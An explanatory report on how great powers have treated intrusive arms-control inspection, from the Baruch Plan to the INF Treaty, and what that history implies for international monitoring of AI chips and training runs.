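# Great-power attitudes toward intrusive verification and the prospects for monitoring AI compute

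## What intrusive verification is and what it would mean for AI compute

Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. It is intrusive when it requires access to a state's territory, sites, equipment or data, beyond what another state can observe from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first missile treaties, in the 1970s, largely with satellites. Under a 1987 treaty, they began admitting each other's inspectors to missile sites. In the 2020s, researchers proposed comparable checks on compute, meaning the specialized chips that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) and the calculations done on them. Such checks would need working technology and the consent of the United States, China and probably Russia. The best evidence of whether these states would consent is how they have treated inspectors in the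 past.

### How states verify an agreement

*Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides verification into three phases. The parties monitor one another's activities, analysts study the results, and each government then judges whether the others are complying. The last phase is partly political because governments weigh other things alongside the technical findings.

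No verification system removes all doubt, so verification is adequate when a government decides it can accept the doubt that remains. How much it will accept differs from one agreement to the next. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission adopted 16 principles of verification. Under one, the parties can judge adequacy only within the context of a particular agreement. Another makes verification depend on consent, with states either verifying an agreement themselves or having an organization do so at their request and with their explicit permission.

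American, Russian and Chinese specialists sat, in a personal capacity, on the 25-member panel behind the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023). The panel adopted the report by consensus. It noted that there was no internationally agreed definition of nuclear disarmament verification and wrote a working one: a process, driven by the parties to a specific agreement, of gathering and analysing information by agreed methods to assess compliance. The experts disagreed about what inspectors should look at. Some wanted to include missiles and bombers, while others wanted to include only nuclear material and the plants that handle it.

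### A scale of intrusiveness

The least intrusive form of verification is national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which it uses without the other side's help. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, gives the classic formula, under which each side would use its national technical means, would not interfere with the other's, and would not deliberately conceal anything from them. Neither side had to admit inspectors or even change its existing construction practices.

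The next form of verification is the declaration, in which a state reports what it has and where, including things a satellite might have missed. Britain, for example, declares its chemical activities every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical weapons ban. It filed its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025 (UK government, *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*). Even a false declaration has some value, because inspectors may be able to catch the lie if the report is detailed enough. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a visit to a single base can disprove a report that lists missiles base by base, while a state that reports only its total number of missiles is hard to catch in a lie.

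Those visits are on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors go to a place inside the inspected state. UNIDIR calls on-site activities the most intrusive component of verification. Routine inspections cover places that the state has already declared, and the work is often plain. Inspectors count objects, measure them with tape and compare the results with the declaration. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons, the quota was 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

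Portal monitoring means continuously watching what leaves a factory without having free access to its interior. Baker describes how Washington and Moscow each posted 30 monitors to live beside missile assembly plants in the other's territory, at three plants in all. The monitors did not enter the plants. Anything large enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, where they looked at it, measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it when necessary.

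The challenge inspection, at the far end of the scale, is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, where a violation is suspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. It has up to 36 hours after the team arrives to bring it to the site, and the two sides may then negotiate the boundary of the inspection for up to 72 hours. The state must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. A state that receives the minimum notice and uses every permitted delay can therefore keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days after learning the location, although they may watch the exits and check departing vehicles once they reach the perimeter.

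Managed access rules soften that demand by letting the inspected state hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the convention, a host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

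### What the main treaties check

The US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties limited weapons ready for use and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Under the earliest treaties, each side relied on national technical means to check the other's compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles, added declarations, inspections and portal monitoring. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. It expired on 5 February 2026, and Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reported that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. The US, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised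 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ten months after the treaty expired, there were still no US negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China has never been party to an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms.

Test bans forbid nuclear explosions, which outsiders can often detect from far away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 16 laboratories and 321 stations that pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. More than 90 percent of these facilities are running, according to *Overview of the verification regime* by the CTBTO, the organization preparing to implement the treaty, and the network detected every nuclear test that North Korea declared. Baker counts the network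 among national technical means, while UNIDIR lists it separately. UNIDIR's classification fits better because an international body distributes the data and the stations do not belong to one rival watching another.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, any member could request an on-site inspection if the sensors pointed to a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO's *On-site inspection* describes this as effectively a challenge inspection, which the inspected state could not refuse. A team would arrive within six days and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days. The treaty is not yet in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and some have not.

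Safeguards on civil nuclear material support the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track uranium and plutonium because getting material fit for a weapon is the hardest step in making a bomb, and both metals are fairly rare and emit radiation. In 2024 IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. For a long time the system concentrated on declared plants, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access to undeclared places. The treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States, Russia and China are among the five states it recognizes as nuclear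 powers, so the world's most widely applied inspection system provides little evidence of how they would treat inspectors at their own weapons sites.

The chemical weapons ban of 1993 applies the same rules to every party, including all three of these powers, rather than dividing them into two tiers. It forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and it defines a chemical weapon by intent, since many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses. States declare relevant chemicals and plants, and OPCW inspectors visit them. When UNIDIR surveyed the system in 2024, no state had called for a challenge inspection.

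The table draws on UNIDIR's comparison of these agreements and on Baker's account of safeguards.

| Agreement | Declarations | Regular inspections | Access to undeclared places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | None as a routine | None | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Yes | Yes, with portal monitoring | None |
| New START, 2010–2026 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 (not in force) | Voluntary notice of large chemical explosions | None | On request, once in force |
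| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes | Mainly under an Additional Protocol |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but never used |

### Chips, training runs and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which companies first designed for video games. A training run is the long calculation in which thousands of these chips repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. A data center is the building that houses the chips, their power supply and cooling, and the cables that let them work as one machine.

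Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 29 days to reach 10^25. In practice, a limit on the size of training runs therefore limits how many chips someone can use together and for how long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that the compute used for training had doubled about every six months for a decade. At that pace, a fixed limit would be ten times too low after around 20 months.

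Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on chips because the other ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to see. The board gives five reasons for focusing on chips: advanced AI requires large amounts of compute, big clusters of chips are physically conspicuous, suppliers can withhold chips from customers, inspectors can count and measure chips, and few companies make or own them. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Such controls would resemble nuclear safeguards, with chips in the place of uranium and plutonium. The board also identifies ways to evade them, including smuggling chips and renting data center capacity in another country.

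An AI agreement would also differ from older treaties in what inspectors have to check. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base learns most of what a missile treaty requires inspectors to verify. An AI agreement might limit data centers, and satellites could find many of them by their cooling equipment and waste heat. But it might also limit training runs, and a forbidden run may look just like a permitted one to an inspector walking through a data center. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity before a visit could expose an unauthorized run. Managed access also becomes harder, because the operator of a chemical plant can log off the computers and still show inspectors the tanks and pipes, but inspectors at a data center need to check the computers themselves.

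Compute monitoring means any arrangement that lets another party check where AI chips are, how many there are or what their owners use them for. Methods could range from satellite images to attestation, in which a device issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, location or activity. The hardest case is sensitive compute, meaning chips that militaries, intelligence agencies or leading AI developers use and whose exposure a state would regard as a security loss. Access that proves compliance can also reveal facts a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

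Baker thought in 2023 that, with enough preparation, worries about secrecy could be reduced to a level that states had already managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But Baker also expected governments to tolerate less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security then ranked low among their concerns. AI security may rank higher now, and a government that comes to see AI as decisive for its security has more reason both to want checks on its rivals and to keep inspectors away from its own machines. It is an open question whether powers that have often refused inspectors would allow monitoring of sensitive compute.

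## Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

To check whether a missile base holds more missiles than a treaty allows, inspectors have to go inside, where they may also learn how well the host maintains its other weapons and how an enemy could attack them. The host cannot take this knowledge back if relations break down. It can safely admit the inspectors only if its rival will still prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what they learned. Otherwise the host does better to refuse, even when it is complying in full.

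After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq may have resisted UN weapons inspections partly because they threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq did plan to restart the programs once sanctions ended, but almost all the visits it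 obstructed were to sites that mattered to Saddam's own safety.

### A model of when a state accepts inspection

Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a bargaining game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm. In each period, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to spend an amount k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors than when A relies on its own satellites and spies. Both sides value the future less than the present, so they multiply the next period's payoffs by δ, a number below 1. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share as long as B does not arm, and withdraws it if A catches B cheating.

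Lightly simplified, the condition that keeps B from cheating in secret is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here N is what B can expect once it has armed, P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and S is the value the deal saves for the two sides to share. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out. A finds out when the new weapons appear or when monitoring catches a failed attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

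The security requirement protects B from A:

G + [λN + (1 − λ)C − k/δ] ≤ T

G is what A could get from a war or an arms race by using what the inspections revealed. C is what B gets without a deal, and T is the total value in dispute. The bracketed term is the least the deal must give B to keep it from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The two sides' minimum demands must therefore add up to no more than T.

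Wider access raises τ, which helps meet the transparency requirement, but it may also raise G, which makes the security requirement harder to meet. τ_min is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, and τ_max is the highest level that is still safe for B. If A's own satellites and spies are not good enough, the two sides can agree on inspections only when τ_min ≤ τ_max.

The obstacle to an agreement is that A cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns from inspections. If inspections revealed nothing A could exploit, B could open up until A was certain to catch any violation, however much B stood to gain from cheating, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Fear of cheating therefore cannot prevent an agreement by itself.

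### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 100 points in total and δ is 0.8. B loses 2 points by attempting to arm, and the attempt succeeds one time in four. Once armed, B can expect 55 points. Without a deal, B expects 30 and A expects 65, and B's arming wastes the other 5. The rivals could sign an agreement that A verifies by satellite or by inspecting either a civilian fuel plant or a missile base.

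| | Satellites only | Inspectors at the fuel plant | Inspectors at the missile base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a failed attempt to arm | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| What A could get from conflict | 50 | 52 | 70 |
| Least A will accept from a deal | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Least B will accept from a deal | 37.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| Sum of the two minimums | 102.9 | 99.4 | 103.8 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

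With satellites alone, B has such a good chance of cheating undetected that A would have to offer it 37.9 points to stay honest. That would leave A with less than the 65 it can get without a deal. Inspectors at the fuel plant reduce the offer B needs to 34.4, which leaves A with at least 65 and makes a deal possible.

At the missile base, inspectors would be just as good at catching B, but A would also learn enough to win 70 points in a conflict, leaving B with 20. B's minimum there depends on what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Arming would use up 2 points now and give B a one-in-four chance of 55 points in the next period and otherwise 30, an average of 36.25. Multiplying that by 0.8 and subtracting the 2 points gives a value today of 27, equal to a promise of 33.75 points from the next period on. A's 70 and B's 33.75 add up to more than 100, so B admits inspectors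 to the fuel plant but refuses them at the missile base.

Coe and Vaynman explain the nuclear agreement between the United States and Iran in the same way. The agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, because visits to those bases could have given Washington targets for a later attack.

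Their evidence from the years between the world wars also fits. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain resisted, partly because a minister feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". It worried in particular that France, which it had promised to defend, would see how little the promise was worth. This problem differs somewhat from the one in the model, where the danger comes from the rival that does the monitoring.

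The arms races in these cases accounted for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending would have been prevented by better ways of protecting secrets.

### Which technologies make the problem worse

Some weapons are much easier to verify than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A verifier needs more access when the two are hard to tell apart. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

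Long-range missiles in silos can be monitored without exposing many secrets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of launch site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets, now larger, still flew from well-known surface pads. American analysts could tell them apart from above, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles and space rockets had come to look different. In the model, either change would raise τ without exposing more secrets.

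*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The plant around it may also contain valuable commercial processes. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in a "dead zone", where verification requires deep access but such access would expose too much. The ban on biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, partly for this reason and partly because negotiators quarreled over export controls and biodefense research.

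Nuclear material falls between these extremes. The same plant can make reactor fuel and bomb fuel, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but raised no security concerns beyond the civil nuclear program.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies in this way and found that arms control had failed for almost every one in the dead zone. They expect efforts to control AI to fail too, because military and civilian AI systems look alike and both will be everywhere. But they left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their result does not directly cover an agreement on chips. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would avoid the need to separate military runs from civilian ones, but it would still require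 a way to measure runs inside buildings that hold other secrets.

### How much doubt a government will accept

In the model, both states know every payoff and can work out how much monitoring is enough. Real governments have to judge this, and they are often divided at home over the answer. Coe and Vaynman see these disputes as a result of the trade-off, with domestic hawks objecting because the other side will not accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them.

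Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studies verification, gives politics a larger role. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), she recounts that in the early nuclear years Washington wanted proof that intrusive inspections worked before it would accept any limits on weapons. By the 1960s, an influential group of American strategists considered verification adequate if it could deter militarily significant violations or reveal them in time to prevent harm to national security. Satellites could meet this standard for modest agreements. The Reagan administration later took office believing that the main danger was untrustworthy Soviet leaders. In her account, how much verification a government demands depends on such beliefs about the adversary and about what nuclear weapons are for, and technical experts cannot settle these questions.

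The long effort to ban nuclear tests gives this view its best support. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, a gap that better seismic monitoring could not have closed. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that states agreed on verification when key players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought workable checks would not be too burdensome. Players who did not want significant arms control made the real difficulties worse to block it. The Reagan administration eventually announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, which suggests that verification had not been the main obstacle. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article, reached a similar conclusion and accused opponents of a ban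 of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring.

Technical facts limit what each side can plausibly claim. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The two sides disagreed about how easily a cheater could dig one and keep it secret, and each chose the assumptions that suited it. Better instruments can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but a government that does not want the treaty can still demand more verification.

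### Whether these problems feed one another in AI

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that each of these difficulties would make the others worse in an AI agreement. His test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. The agreement would give warning but impose no caps. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong.

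To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could also use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilize its compute and which sites do national security work. The inspected state fears this, so it supplies less data. The other side becomes less sure of compliance, and opponents of the agreement cite the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which revives the fear of espionage. AI adds to the problem because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run may also be better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records, including those a rival has stored for years.

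Daley proposes to slow this loop with monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this property filterability. The idea extends Vaynman's argument in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that a new technology's effect on arms control depends partly on whether states can show that they control the information it gathers.

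Much of the loop depends on not having such a filter. If chips could prove the size of a training run and reveal nothing else, their owner could keep the rest secret without raising doubts about compliance, because the withheld data would have no bearing on it. Stricter checks would not revive the fear of espionage either, since more of these proofs would expose no more secrets. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that monitoring frontier compute could do the same against a hostile state. But even a partial filter could weaken the loop. In the 1980s American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time, and devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

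Even a good filter would not remove the political step, since the test-ban record shows that opponents can use whatever doubt remains. Progress in algorithms would give them new reasons for doubt, because a developer who needs less compute for the same result can stay under a threshold it would once have exceeded.

Daley's claim that better analysis can make agreement harder is less certain. If AI made satellite images and other outside evidence more informative, a state might need fewer inspectors. A rival can also study power use, hiring and publications without a treaty, so the only secrets that count against signing are the extra ones it could learn by combining that evidence with the treaty's data. Losing those could still be serious. Daley does not estimate the size of either effect, so it is unclear whether the loop would grow or settle down.

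Even with a perfect filter, the declaration itself would give a rival useful intelligence. A series of declarations would show how often a laboratory trains large models. Daley thinks states might accept this if neither side expects a small lead in AI to last. A state that expects its lead to become permanent would lose by warning its rival, and would have little reason to join unless the rival could offer enough in return.

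## How Moscow moved from refusing inspectors to admitting them, 1946–1991

For four decades the Soviet Union refused most inspection, usually calling it a cover for espionage. Then, in July 1988, American officers began measuring missiles at Soviet bases. Even before then, Moscow had several times offered inspections of its own design, and those offers show which kinds of access it could tolerate.

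### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and look for secret work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*, Baruch took most of the plan from an earlier American report but made one major change. The report had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, while Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

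Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the weapons outright. His stated objections to the American plan concerned sovereignty. According to a July 1946 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, he argued that an autonomous control agency was incompatible with the UN Charter and said his government would keep its veto.

In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But this control would operate within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes Stalin and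 Molotov's cables, cautions that their attention to the wording does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

In December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an article from the period, argued that Moscow saw its closure to foreign observers as one of its most strategic defensive weapons. That is plausible, but better rules for inspectors would hardly have saved the plan, because the Soviet government was secretly building its first bomb and had nothing to gain from a system designed to stop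 it.

### Open Skies, 1955

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them, so that neither could prepare a surprise attack unseen. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to study the idea, but the Communist Party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it at the buffet afterwards.

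In *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador in Moscow, recorded Khrushchev's objections and called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would only let both intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He also objected that the proposal would leave armaments as they were, when the way to reduce tension was to cut them. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, agreed with him as a military man.

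On 10 May Moscow had put forward a rival plan to post inspectors at places such as ports and airports, where they could detect any forward movement of armies. Eisenhower offered to accept it if Khrushchev would accept aerial inspection, but got no reply, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). A year later Eisenhower complained to Bulganin that Moscow still rejected aerial inspection as an intelligence operation, although he had agreed to ground inspection.

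The two plans would have exposed different things, because an inspector at a port sees what passes through it, whereas an aircraft photographs everything beneath it, including bases the other side has not yet found. In November 1956 the Soviet government said it would consider aerial photography, but only within 800 kilometers of the line between the two alliances. NATO (1956) judged this the only new feature of substance in the Soviet declaration. Measured from the border between the two German states, 800 kilometers reaches roughly to the Soviet frontier, so the aircraft could have photographed Poland and much of France but very little of the Soviet Union.

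Neither version came into force. The United States began photographing Soviet territory without permission in 1956, using the high-flying U-2 aircraft.

### Three inspections or seven, 1958–1963

The test-ban talks brought the two sides closest to agreement on inspectors. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. It would still be hard to tell whether some tremors were explosions or earthquakes, and Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of a sample of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that Eisenhower also saw inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". The Soviet suspicion that inspectors would do more than study tremors therefore had some basis.

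Soviet negotiators at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each inspection, and wanted mainly local staff at the control posts. They later dropped the veto and usually offered three visits a year. The United States asked for 20, a fifth of the unidentified tremors expected on Soviet territory. The gap narrowed in the spring of 1960, until Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May and relations collapsed. In late 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and insisted that each side rely on its own instruments.

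The following year, Moscow again moved toward accepting verification. Scientists meeting in London had discussed unmanned seismic stations, and Khrushchev (1962) accepted two or three of them on the territory of each nuclear state, describing them as "mechanical control without men". In December, after the Cuban missile crisis, he also offered two or three inspections a year, apparently thinking Washington had already lowered its demand to between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number the American negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten.

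Kennedy also tried to ease Soviet fears of espionage. He would accept any reasonable precaution while inspectors traveled to a site, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a limited area. He acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur at a sensitive defense installation, and thought the two sides could work out an arrangement for such cases. Khrushchev replied in January that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he had offered it only to reach an agreement.

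By April 1963 the West had reduced its demand to seven inspections. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested in a joint letter (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963) spreading a quota over several years so that each side could use its visits more flexibly. They wrote that Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the details, while the Western governments would not fix a number until they knew how the inspections would work. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, but Moscow did not go above three.

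Khrushchev had explained his worries more fully to the departing American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, in July 1962. They were discussing general disarmament and an American proposal to inspect only a share of Soviet territory at each stage. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and the Americans knew where they were, so Washington could easily arrange to inspect them all. He added that the Americans would have to know the total to check a 30 percent cut. In his report, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was worried about the location of his missiles but probably cared more about hiding his relative weakness. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position," which supports Thompson's conclusion.

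Soviet military weakness explains why Khrushchev disliked inspectors, but it does less to explain why he would accept three visits a year and not seven. A team confined to a small area around a tremor would learn little about the size of the Soviet missile force. By then, both sides also saw the number as a test of who would give way. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It required no inspectors, and underground testing continued.

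### Satellites and a narrow exception in the 1970s

The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s avoided the question of inspectors by relying on national technical means, such as satellites. By signing the ABM Treaty, Moscow accepted much of the photography from orbit that Khrushchev had refused to allow from aircraft. It could not easily stop American satellites, and it now had its own. The SALT II agreement of 1979 added agreed figures for each side's weapons and a limit on encrypting missile test data. The two governments later disputed that limit.

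The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1976, limited any single explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as the limit for weapon tests. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosives for engineering and wanted to keep the option of firing several at once, for example to dig a canal. The treaty allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could measure each one separately. Distant seismometers were poor at this because the shock waves from explosions seconds apart overlap, so either country could have hidden an oversized weapon test in a group.

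For groups of explosions totalling more than 150 kilotons, the host therefore had to admit observers with instruments. Moscow agreed to accept foreigners at a place and time it chose, far from its missile bases, for a project it could not otherwise carry out. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the Soviet Union had stopped such explosions, and no observers ever went.

### Gorbachev's first offers, 1985–1986

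Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and suspended nuclear testing that August. In December he wrote to President Ronald Reagan that American inspectors could visit Soviet test sites if the United States joined the suspension. Six other countries would first monitor both sides with seismic instruments, and the inspectors would settle any remaining doubts.

Washington welcomed the inspections but refused the condition. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that officials suspected a publicity campaign, since Moscow knew that Reagan intended to keep testing. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada, but they had not come. Both leaders offered inspections in support of the policy they already preferred, which was a halt to testing for Gorbachev and continued testing for Reagan. The Soviet offer carried little risk for Moscow as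 long as the Americans were unlikely to accept it.

The Stockholm accord of September 1986 was a firmer commitment. The Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to let others inspect them. These challenge inspections covered troop movements, not weapons plants. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, notes that the host could not refuse a team. But a team had only four officers, a state could inspect a member of the opposing alliance only once a year, and the host could keep inspectors out of restricted areas and defense installations. The signatories carried out five inspections in 1987, one of them American.

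This was still the first time Moscow had bound itself to admit Western military inspectors on request. Military exercises suited Moscow as a subject for inspection because the troops are already in the open, and Khrushchev's 1955 plan had been meant to detect the same kind of forward movement.

### The INF Treaty, 1987–1988

Until early 1987 Gorbachev refused any deal on intermediate-range missiles without one on long-range weapons and missile defense. He dropped this condition in February. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place in March, and the Soviet side surprised the Americans by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a more intrusive inspection system than the United States was prepared to adopt. The United States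 then began to reconsider opening its own sites.

The treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed in December opened only listed sites connected with the banned missiles, though there had been talk of inspections at any time and place. General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspection center, told a Soviet newspaper that inspectors named the site after arriving in the country, that the hosts had up to nine hours to take them there, and that the visit lasted up to 24 hours.

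In the first round, in July and August 1988, inspectors compared what was at each site with what its owner had declared. The table combines the National Security Archive's totals for missiles destroyed by 1991 with the Federation of American Scientists' figures for the first round.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles destroyed | 957 | 169 |
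| All missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| First-round inspections received | 114 | 31 |
| Sites covered in the first round | 129 | 21 |
| Plant with resident foreign inspectors | Votkinsk | Magna, Utah |

Each side's sites included those in allied countries. Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites, probably because he includes Votkinsk, which had a permanent post instead of a first-round visit. In the treaty's first full year, the two sides had the right to more than 340 inspections.

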